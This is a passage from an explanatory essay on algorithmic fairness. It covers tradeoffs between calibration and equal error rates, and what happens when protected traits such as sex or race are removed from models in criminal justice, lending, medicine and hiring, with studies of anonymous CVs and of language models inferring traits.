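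A blind score is calibrated within groups only if men and women with the same score reoffend at the same rate. If they don't, the court can restore calibration by using sex and scoring the men 40% and the women 20%. But with a threshold of 25%, it would then flag every man and no woman, including all 60 men who would not reoffend and none of the 80 women who would not. The blind court treated the two groups identically, whereas using sex corrects the scores but makes the gap in error rates as large as possible.

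The example is extreme because these people differ only in sex. In practice, men and women also have different records, so a blind tool usually selects them at different rates too.

### Reaching equal selection rates without using the trait

Some engineers have tried to combine blind decisions with equal selection rates. They use the trait while training the model, penalize the model for selecting the groups at different rates, and then run it without the trait. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods disparate learning processes. If the trait is gender, a model trained this way can only raise women's selection rate by rewarding other characteristics that are more common among women.

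Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. The men had 11 years of experience on average and the women had 5, and past employers had hired on experience alone. The women also tended to have longer hair. A published method for reducing the gap in hiring rates brought them almost level by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and several long-haired men got jobs they wouldn't have got on experience alone.

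Few employers would give a hiring tool data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To imitate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training the model. The other information on the form, such as country and research interests, only weakly indicated sex, but the method still used it. The model turned down 43 people whom an ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose applications resembled those of men.

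*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how the method could affect a whole field by favouring applicants in areas that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in areas with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is at a disadvantage because few women choose that subject, which may discourage other women from following her.

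Separate thresholds avoid this problem, because the college takes the men and the women with the best chances. Any other choice with the same number of men and women would replace someone with a weaker applicant of the same sex. Lipton and colleagues prove that a blind model can match this accuracy only by making the same decisions. It could do so if the rest of the form revealed everyone's sex, but then it would be using sex indirectly. They add that using blind models this way gives companies a reason to collect information that reveals sex and predicts nothing else.

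In the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the blind method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On four of five public datasets, separate thresholds brought the ratio between groups to about 100% and were as accurate as the blind method. On the fifth, census data about income, the blind method lowered the ratio from 31% to 29%, while separate thresholds raised it to 53%.

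Greater accuracy won't persuade someone who thinks it wrong to set different cut-offs for men and women. But they should also be uneasy about the blind method, since an employer that trains its tool to reward long hair because women have it is still taking sex into account.

### A budget for unfairness

How far from equality does a tool have to be? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it isn't calibrated within each group. They prove that

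error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × prevalence gap.

The mean squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prevalence gap is group A's share of the people who would succeed minus its share of the people who would fail. In the hiring example, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

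Error imbalance is based on the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is based on the difference between their success rates among people with the same score. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population with that outcome or score, multiplied by group A's share of those people and by group B's share. Differences therefore count most where there are many people from both groups.

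The proof splits up covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let Y be the outcome, S the score, and G = 1 for group A and 0 for group B:

1. Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(S, G).
2. Cov(S, G) = error imbalance + Var(S) × prevalence gap.
3. Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × prevalence gap.

Combining the three lines gives error imbalance + miscalibration = (Var(Y) − Var(S)) × prevalence gap. For a calibrated score, Var(Y) − Var(S) is the score's mean squared error.

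We can check this on the hiring table by giving everyone the tool selects a score of 0.8, and everyone it rejects a score of 0.3 in group A and 0.133 in group B. The mean squared error is 0.1567, so the budget is 0.1567 × 0.2 = 0.0313. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so the whole budget must be error imbalance. Among people who would succeed, the average score is 0.70 in group A and 0.667 in group B. Among those who would fail, it is 0.45 in group A and 0.222 in group B. Each difference has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the two contribute 0.0040 and 0.0273, which add up to 0.0313.

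The employer can use this budget differently. It could stop using group membership in the scores and give all rejected applicants the same score of 0.2. Or it could equalize the error rates with the lottery described earlier, which gave both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. Calibrated scores would then be 0.727 for selected applicants and 0.222 for rejected applicants.

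| | Mean squared error | Budget | Error imbalance | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that use the group | 0.157 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0 |
| One score for all rejects | 0.160 | 0.0320 | 0.0120 | 0.0200 |
| Equal error rates by lottery | 0.187 | 0.0374 | 0 | 0.0374 |

The lottery eliminates error imbalance, but it makes the tool less accurate and increases the budget by about a fifth.

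Elzayn and Goldin tested this on COMPAS, census income, German credit and Portuguese bank marketing data. When they gave models more inputs, mean squared error and total unfairness both fell, closely following the equation. Since the equation is a theorem, this mostly confirms that it works on samples of ordinary size. In a more informative second experiment, they tested methods from two popular fairness toolkits and a model that they penalized for error imbalance. The methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they usually increased the total because they made the models less accurate.

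Another test penalized only the imbalance among people who had the outcome. On some datasets, this also reduced the imbalance among everyone else, but on COMPAS it reversed the direction of that imbalance.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no predictions. That is true of the total, but someone who judges fairness only by error rates would still choose the lottery, which has the largest budget in the table.

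The total can also hide large gaps, because differences in opposite directions cancel. The budget for Hedden's coins is zero, since half the coins in each room land heads. But the scores of coins that land heads average 69% in room A and 52% in room B, while the scores of those that land tails average 31% in room A and 48% in room B. Elzayn and Goldin say that this cancelling is arithmetic and doesn't make the gaps acceptable.

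### What the theorems leave possible

A company can keep its scores calibrated and still equalize one kind of error across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that, unless the company can improve its predictions, the best way to do this is to make them worse for one group by giving some of its members, chosen at random, the group's average score.

With the three hiring scores, capable applicants have an average score of 72.7% in group A and 68.5% in group B. The employer can close this gap by giving a random 33% of group A a score of 60%, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, but weak applicants in group A now average 47% instead of 41%, even further above the 21% in group B.

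The employer cannot equalize the weak applicants' average scores across groups. Group B's average would have to rise from 21% to 41%, but even giving everyone in group B the group's base rate would raise it only to 40%. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. To match the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend, they would have had to make predictions for white defendants that were less accurate than giving them all the same score.

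The method worked well in a test on heart disease. Pleiss and colleagues counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, and the weighted error rate was already similar for middle-aged and older patients. But they doubt that many people would accept a court or hospital ignoring what it knows about someone at random. They would prefer to collect better data on the group with worse predictions.

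Elzayn and Goldin note that a company can also avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by applying them at different stages, using calibrated scores and then making decisions with equal error rates. The employer's lottery does this. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the lottery's decisions, so precision differs between the groups, at 80% in group A and 64% in group B.

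Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Bell, Bynum and Stoyanovich (2023) are more optimistic about accepting near-equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, they show that slightly relaxing the criteria makes a large set of models acceptable, and argue that fairness on several measures is much more achievable than people had believed.

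These results are compatible, because the criteria can all nearly hold if we allow small gaps between groups and either base rates are similar or predictions are good. Suppose the base rates were 45% and 40%, and precision and true positive rates were 80% in both groups. The false positive rates would be 16.4% and 13.3%, only 3 points apart. With the original base rates of 60% and 40%, raising precision and true positive rates to 95% would bring the false positive rates to 7.5% and 3.3%. But better predictions wouldn't help equalise selection rates. Someone also has to decide what counts as a small gap, and 3 points may matter more in a prison sentence than in an advert.

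Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the smallest gaps a useful tool can have. For a yes-or-no decision,

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × base-rate gap ≤ selection-rate gap + error-rate gap,

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The employer's lottery is exactly at this limit, with 50 × 0.2 = 10 points on the left and a 10-point gap in selection rates on the right. They also computed the best available rules on three datasets. Requiring exactly equal error rates cost the harder-to-predict group nothing in any of 30 tests. All the lost usefulness came from the group that was easier to predict.

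Even a company that wants only one kind of equality may be unable to get it. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, describes three obstacles:

- Some groups are harder to judge. If the best possible test misdiagnoses 10% of older patients, a hospital can have equal error rates only by misdiagnosing at least 10% of younger patients too.
- Data run out. Even when the records contain no errors and a perfect rule exists, no training method can guarantee similar results for a small group from a limited sample.
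- A simple model may be unable to represent a pattern that is specific to one group, however much data it has.

The result about limited data describes the worst case, so a particular company may do much better.

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is more than a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example that fits job performance. Suppose workers' marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a tool can tell only whether someone will be above or below 50. It predicts 75 for the top half and 25 for the bottom half. Group A makes up 90% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half, but within each half, the two groups have the same spread of marks. The predictions are calibrated because, for example, people with a prediction of 75 average 75 in both groups. They are also balanced because people who will get the same mark have the same prediction whichever group they belong to. Both criteria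 hold even though the predictions are imprecise and the groups' average marks are 70 and 30.

This works because the tool makes no mistakes about the difference that separates the groups. A real tool would put some people in the wrong half. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict returns if group A's share of workers rises steadily with the mark and the predictions for any two workers never differ by more than their marks do. The example breaks the second condition, since a worker who gets 51 has a prediction 50 points higher than one who gets 49.

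### Why passing a list of tests does not prove fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor cannot guarantee a tool is fair by running a finite list of tests, however long. If the groups' data differ at all, a tool that passes every test on the list will still fail some other test. Unlike the other conflicts, this one remains even when the base rates are equal.

For example, an auditor might compare selection rates at thresholds of 50% and 60%. In each group of 1,000 people, 400 score above 60% and another 100 score between 50% and 60%, so the tool passes both checks. But those 100 people all score 58% in group A and 52% in group B. If the employer moves the threshold to 55%, it selects 500 people from group A and 400 from group B. The auditor can add a check at 55%, but selection rates could still differ at another threshold.

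The general proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If every test gives zero, the arrow is at right angles to all those directions, and a new test that points along the arrow will detect the difference.

The more tests a tool passes, the smaller any hidden difference can be. Matsui Smola and Smola work out which tests reveal the most, and on the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two was too small to measure. They also show that a calibrated score must become more accurate as it passes more tests of separation, though the guarantee is weak. With base rates 20 points apart, a score might have to pass 2,499 of the best tests to guarantee an average error of at most 10 points.

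The theorem's standard is also very demanding, because any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel would reject that standard, since they think a fair tool should reflect real differences in risk. An auditor who cares about only a limited family of measures can check them all. For example, ten tests are enough to check every weighted sum of ten items on the application form.

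## What happens to accuracy and to each group when the trait is removed

The earlier example of a blind court had equal numbers of men and women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend. In real courts, most defendants are men. If 800 men and 200 women have the same criminal record, the best blind score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The best blind estimate is always an average weighted by group size, so the error is larger for the smaller group. Removing the trait matters only if the groups still differ after the model has used all its other inputs, and researchers have measured that remaining difference for defendants, borrowers, patients and job seekers.

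### Defendants

The COMPAS scores in Broward County did not take gender into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel found in 2018 that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with that score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and the two-point difference held across the scale. A court that detained everyone with a score of 6 or more would therefore have detained some women and released men who were just as likely to reoffend. By considering gender, it could have detained fewer people, especially women, without making the public less safe.

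This assumes that the records are equally reliable for both sexes. Justice Brennan suspected that police in Oklahoma let women off for drunk driving that would have gotten a man arrested. If police treat women more leniently in this way, part of the difference between men's and women's records comes from policing.

Wisconsin uses risk tools that take gender into account, and Eric Loomis challenged this after a judge saw his COMPAS report at sentencing. The formula was secret, so the two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS scored everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that either use was acceptable, because a tool that ignored gender would misestimate the risk of both men and women.

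The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule that Oklahoma's beer law violated, so the court did not decide whether there was one. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It had no evidence that COMPAS was accurate in Wisconsin, because nobody had yet tested the tool on the state's population.

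### Borrowers

Women also tend to do better as borrowers than their records suggest. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) used public data from a global online lender to simulate different countries' laws. Singapore lets lenders collect and use gender, the EU and Canada let them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, and the United States forbids both.

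Suppose that among applicants with three years of work experience, 90% of women and 75% of men repay, and loans require at least an 80% chance of repayment. A lender that uses gender approves the women and rejects the men. If 80% of past borrowers with this much experience were men, a blind lender scores everyone at 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 90% = 78% and rejects them all, including the women, 90% of whom would have repaid.

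Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that withholding gender made discrimination, measured by comparing precision for men and women, nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25%. As with error rates, a gap in precision alone doesn't prove that the lender holds women to a higher standard, but a gap that grows when the lender stops using gender is harder to attribute to other causes.

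Lenders that are allowed to collect gender but not use it in scoring can rebalance the training data. If half of the past borrowers in the example were women, the blind score would rise to 82.5%. The lender would then approve everyone, which would help the women but also give loans to men with only a 75% chance of repaying. Kelley and colleagues found that such methods reduced discrimination, with varying effects on profit. They got better results by guessing each applicant's gender from other data, which cut discrimination by almost 70% and slightly increased profit, although a lender that does this is no longer meaningfully blind to gender.

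*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019 using a model that excluded race and gender. The law stops such lenders from recording these traits, so the researchers estimated their probabilities from borrowers' names and locations.

A lender that prices risk correctly should earn a similar return from every group, or slightly more from riskier groups if it wants compensation for the risk. This lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% from men and 9.1% from women. Black borrowers and men were also among the riskiest groups, so their loans were cheap for their level of risk, while women paid too much.

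To find out why, Coots and colleagues trained one model with race and gender and another without them. The blind model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender corrected both errors and would have changed the lender's decisions as follows.

| | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
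| Black borrowers | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | almost none |

So removing gender from this lender's model cost women money, while removing race saved Black borrowers money. Nyarko and colleagues proposed allowing a trait only when using it helps the protected group. Under that rule, this lender could use gender but not race.

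Overall accuracy barely changed. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model rated the defaulter as the higher risk 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model that used the traits. These overall figures don't show how removing the traits affected particular borrowers.

The lender did not share its risk scores, so these models are reconstructions. But the lender's interest rates support the finding, because at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The study can't show whether the lender wrongly refused some applicants, since nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

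### Kidneys and lungs

The largest real-world test of removing a trait has been in medicine. For years, doctors adjusted common measurements of kidney and lung function according to whether the patient was Black.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Black Americans have higher creatinine levels on average, so the older equations raised their estimates, by about 16% in the widely used 2009 version. That could delay a transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to build up waiting time once their estimated function falls to about 20. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 before the adjustment, the adjustment would raise it to about 21, and the patient would have to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

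A joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that estimates kidney function without using race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The developers refitted this 2021 equation to data from everyone, so it is a compromise that lowers estimates for Black patients and raises them for others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease. Williams argues that the old equations already led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function.

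The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, found that removing the race adjustment from older kidney function equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. But the new creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people.

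Measuring another blood marker, cystatin C, may make the argument less important, because it can provide much of the information that doctors had been getting from race. The English researchers found no evidence of an ethnic difference in accuracy for equations that included cystatin C. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled several studies, puts the average error of equations that combine the two markers at −1.8 units for both Black and non-Black people, though the figure for Black people is much less certain.

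The American transplant network required race-free estimates of kidney function for new patients in 2022, and centres also had to recalculate waiting times for Black patients already on their lists. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible for extra waiting time. Only 109 received it, gaining 2.7 years on average. Another 104 had no old laboratory results to support the change, and nine had died.

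In a lung test, a doctor compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations predicted lower amounts for Black people. Doctors often treat a result below 80% of the predicted amount as a problem. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.0 litres. If the race-adjusted equation gives a predicted amount of 3.5 litres, the result is 86%, but if the race-neutral equation gives 3.9 litres, the result is 77%.

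In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to race-neutral equations moved 22.8% of Black people to a more severe category and 19.3% of white people to a less severe one. Hardly anyone in either group moved the other way.

A worse lung function result can help or hurt a patient, depending on who uses it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations Would Affect Disease Classification* reports national projections by James Diao and colleagues. The race-neutral equations would disqualify 754,000 more Black people from firefighting and make 1.27 million more white people eligible. They would also raise disability payments to Black veterans by $1.1 billion a year and cut payments to white veterans by $524 million. Yet they predicted symptoms, new disease and death about as well as the old equations.

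*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* suggests that the new categories are more accurate. The study tracked patients over time at a single centre. Black patients labelled abnormal only by the new equation followed much the same course as those labelled abnormal by both equations. You would expect this if the old adjustment had treated real lung damage, for example from pollution, as normal for Black people.

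### How many medical decisions change?

Kidney and lung equations measure how well an organ works now. The case for using race is stronger in medical models that predict disease, because the patient usually benefits from an accurate prediction. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that doctors should treat race like any other fact that improves a prediction, even if nobody knows why it does.

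Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, tested how much patients would gain from this. They used health survey data on about 18,000 Americans to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race. Among Asian patients to whom the blind model gave a 1% risk, about 2% had diabetes, and among white patients to whom it gave a 2% risk, just under 1.5% did. Adding income, family history and other facts to the blind model didn't correct these errors.

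But if doctors test everyone with a risk above about 1.5%, the two models lead to the same decision for 84% of Asian patients, 93% of white patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients. Most of the remaining patients are close to the threshold, where a test's benefit roughly equals its cost. Coots and colleagues assumed that a test costs $100, including the patient's time, and that finding a case is worth $7,000. On average, a patient with a 2% risk who misses the test then loses 2% × $7,000 − $100 = $40, and a patient with a 1.3% risk who has an unnecessary test loses $9.

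Using race was worth an average of about $1.50 per person. Asian patients gained nearly $8 each and white patients $1.60. Black and Hispanic patients gained about five cents each, even though the blind model had underestimated their risk too.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues analysed the same survey and emphasized that, if race were ignored, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would have one that wasn't worthwhile. Ignoring race gives many patients slightly worse advice, but few of them are much worse off.

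Later work extended the analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and again found that the benefit of using race was smaller than expected, according to HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024). The researchers assumed that the models using race were accurate, which if anything favours those models. But Coots, Saghafian and colleagues warn in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) that race may matter more when care is scarce. In the diabetes study, if doctors could test only the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and people just below it would lose a test well worth having. Using race would then benefit minority patients roughly ten times as much.

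Lung cancer screening shows that a model can use race for one estimate and not for another. A scan most helps someone who is likely to get cancer and would otherwise live for many years. According to *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, removing race made a screening model underestimate African Americans' risk of dying from lung cancer, which could exclude many who would benefit. But using race to estimate life expectancy also excluded some African Americans, because African Americans die younger on average. The researchers' solution was to keep race in the model but not let anyone become ineligible because of a shorter life expectancy due to race.

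Using race sometimes makes decisions worse. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, adding race made the model more useful for Asian patients but less useful for white and Black patients. When a group is small, a model can learn patterns from it that don't hold for new patients.

Cardiologists have recently dropped race from their guidelines for estimating heart disease risk. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes the change and describes the discomfort of guessing or asking whether a patient is "Black, White, or other". If using race is worth only a few dollars per patient, even a small loss of trust could outweigh that benefit.

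### When a blind model is just as accurate

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) makes the best recent case for blind models. Höltgen and Oliver trained models with and without a protected trait: sex, race or, in Switzerland, citizenship. They used two sets of American census data, on income and employment, each covering over a million people, and Swiss data on 69,372 unemployed people. Removing the trait never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and it narrowed the gap in selection rates between groups by 15% to 80%.

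Removing the trait can change who is selected much more than it changes accuracy, because many people are close to the cutoff. Suppose a model selects everyone with at least a 50% chance of earning a high income. If it instead selects 100 women with a 48% chance in place of 100 men with a 52% chance, the expected number of high earners among those selected falls by only four, but 100 places move from men to women. Computer scientists use the term "model multiplicity" when models with almost the same accuracy can make very different decisions.

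Logistic regression, one of the most common methods, can also exaggerate differences between groups. It adds up points for each fact about a person and converts the total into a probability. Everyone in a group gets the same number of points for belonging to it, but those points change the probability most when it is near 50%. An extra 0.75 points raises a probability of 90% to 95%, but raises 50% to 68%. If the decision threshold is 50%, an adjustment that makes the group averages right can have a much larger effect on people close to the threshold.

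Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with census data from New York, predicting from education and sex alone whether someone earns at least $50,000.

| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Decision trees with sex | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

The first model required a two-year associate's degree from men and a master's degree from women. Decision trees, which can give sex a different effect at each level of education, reduced the gap from 26.5 points to 17.7, so logistic regression caused only part of it. The blind model required the same education from everyone and selected more women than men, because more of the women had advanced degrees.

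Supporters of accurate estimates can object that the blind model was slightly too optimistic about women near the threshold. Höltgen and Oliver judge models by overall accuracy and the gap in selection rates, and neither measure would reveal the kind of error that Coots and colleagues found in lending. Höltgen and Oliver want organisations to try models with and without the protected trait and to justify using it, but they do not recommend blindness everywhere.

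### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service designed an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. Only the middle group would get expensive job training, on the theory that the top group didn't need it and the bottom group wouldn't benefit. The published version deducted points for being a woman, and deducted more from women, but not men, who cared for relatives. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the bottom group.

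Critics accused the service of reinforcing discrimination. Its defenders replied that the model followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". After years of controversy, the service had not put the model into use by 2025.

Höltgen and Oliver couldn't get the Austrian data, so they built a similar system with the Swiss data. It predicted whether someone would work for at least 6 of the next 24 months, and put people with less than a 25% chance of doing so in the bottom group.

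| Model | Men in bottom group | Women in bottom group | Correct ranking of a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Decision trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| Decision trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 69.7% |

Removing gender from the decision trees cut the gap from 4.4 points to 1.6 and hardly affected accuracy. With logistic regression, the gap was small to begin with, so the method doesn't always exaggerate differences.

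The defenders' argument has another weakness, because even a perfect forecast of who will find work doesn't show who would benefit from training. If women with poor job prospects gained the most from a course, using the most accurate model to allocate places would deny them training.

### Hiding names from people

Experiments that hide a trait from recruiters are weak evidence of what hiding it from a model would do. A model trained on past outcomes uses a trait in whatever way improves its predictions. A recruiter who knows an applicant's sex or origin may hold it against them, favour them because of it, or use it to interpret the rest of the CV.

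*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a trial of anonymous CVs run by the French public employment service around 2010. The service randomly chose which of about 1,000 firms would receive CVs without names and other identifying details. Firms that saw the names interviewed about 1 in 10 applicants who came from immigrant families or lived in deprived areas, and 1 in 8 of the others. Firms that received anonymous CVs interviewed 1 in 22 of the first group and 1 in 6 of the others.

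The researchers offer two explanations. Firms could refuse to take part, and those that agreed tended to be already interested in minority applicants, so anonymity stopped them from helping those applicants. Recruiters may also have been more forgiving of a gap in a CV when they knew the applicant came from a poor area. But anonymity did reduce recruiters' tendency to favour applicants of their own sex.

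The Australian government ran a similar test in 2017, which its Behavioural Economics Team described in *Going Blind to See More Clearly*. More than 2,100 public servants shortlisted imaginary applicants for a senior job. Those who saw names were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men than those who didn't, and they also favoured ethnic minority applicants. Because the applicants were imaginary, some participants may have been fairer, or more eager to look fair, than they would be in a real appointment.

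Anonymity has helped elsewhere. In *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2012) studied anonymous job applications in parts of the city government in Gothenburg, Sweden. Women and people of non-Western origin were more likely to get interviews when applications were anonymous, but only women were more likely to get job offers.

The most famous evidence for blinding comes from American orchestras, many of which began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied audition records from several major orchestras in *Orchestrating Impartiality* and concluded that a screen made a woman 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds, and that screens explained perhaps a quarter of the rise in the share of women in orchestras since 1970.

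The study's statistical evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. On average, women did worse than men in blind auditions. Goldin and Rouse thought this was because screens had encouraged less experienced women to apply, so they compared the same musicians with and without a screen. That method is sensible, but only a limited number of musicians had auditioned both ways. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out that the main estimates were too imprecise to support such strong conclusions. Goldin and Rouse had themselves reported that screens seemed to hurt women in semi-final rounds. The results are compatible with a large benefit for women, or with little or none.

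### When blinding helps and when it harms

A blind model underrates a group whose members do better than other people with the same record, as female defendants and borrowers do, and overrates a group whose members do worse, as Black borrowers did on the American platform. A group's overall average isn't enough to tell which will happen, because a group can default more often than others and still default less often than other people with the same credit records.

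Removing the trait has less effect as the other information improves, as with cystatin C in kidney testing. How much it matters also depends on how many people are near the threshold and how much they have to gain or lose, which is a lot when an organisation is rationing something valuable.

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are right. Suppose that among workers with the same CV, 60% of both group A and group B deserve a good rating, but biased supervisors give good ratings to only 50% of group B. A model that uses group membership learns the supervisors' bias and scores group B at 50%. If group B makes up a fifth of the workforce, a blind model scores everyone at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, so group B is scored 2 points too low instead of 10. But if the bias is in the CV, as in the earlier case of teachers who mark Black students down, a blind model does harm.

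When people make the decisions, the effect of hiding a trait depends mainly on how they would have used it. Anonymity helps applicants whom recruiters would have marked down and hurts those whom they would have favoured. A voluntary scheme may mostly attract employers who would have favoured minority applicants, as happened in France.

An organisation can often tell which case it is in by training a model with and without the trait and comparing the results for each group. American lenders mostly can't do this properly, because the law stops them from recording these traits outside mortgage lending.

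## Whether a model can be kept from knowing the trait

Even after a trait is deleted from a model's inputs, the remaining information may reveal it, and language models are good at noticing such clues.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose half of all applicants are women, and each CV contains 101 small details, such as a hobby or a choice of word, that each indicate the right sex 60% of the time. If the details are otherwise unrelated, a program that guesses the sex most of them indicate is right 68% of the time with 5 details, 85% with 25 and 98% with all 101. Details in real CVs overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but the program can still identify most people's sex even when no single detail reveals it.

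Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether models could guess gender and ethnicity from invented Singaporean CVs. The CVs had no names, but the researchers added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate. A perfect guesser scores 1, and random guessing between two equal groups scores about 0.5. When Gemini 3 Flash guessed gender from languages alone, it scored 0.47. Adding activities raised this to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. For ethnicity, languages alone gave a score of about 0.97. Real CVs would be harder, because the researchers chose stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men.

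A clue to a protected trait does harm only if it helps the model make its predictions. The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Reuters reported on in October 2018. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Amazon trained the tool on past hiring dominated by men, and that it learned to mark down words and experiences more common among women. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clues included the names of all-women's colleges. A tool like this doesn't need a field for sex, because if past employers preferred men, anything that suggests an applicant is a woman helps to predict their decisions.

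### How well language models guess

A language model can often infer a person's race from their name. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Its guesses matched the voters' self-reported race 83.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With surnames alone, accuracy fell to 69.7%. Accuracy also depends on local naming customs. The model correctly identified whether Indian members of parliament came from a Scheduled Caste or a Scheduled Tribe in 129 of 130 cases, but it picked the correct religious sect, out of seven, for only 64.3% of Lebanese voters.

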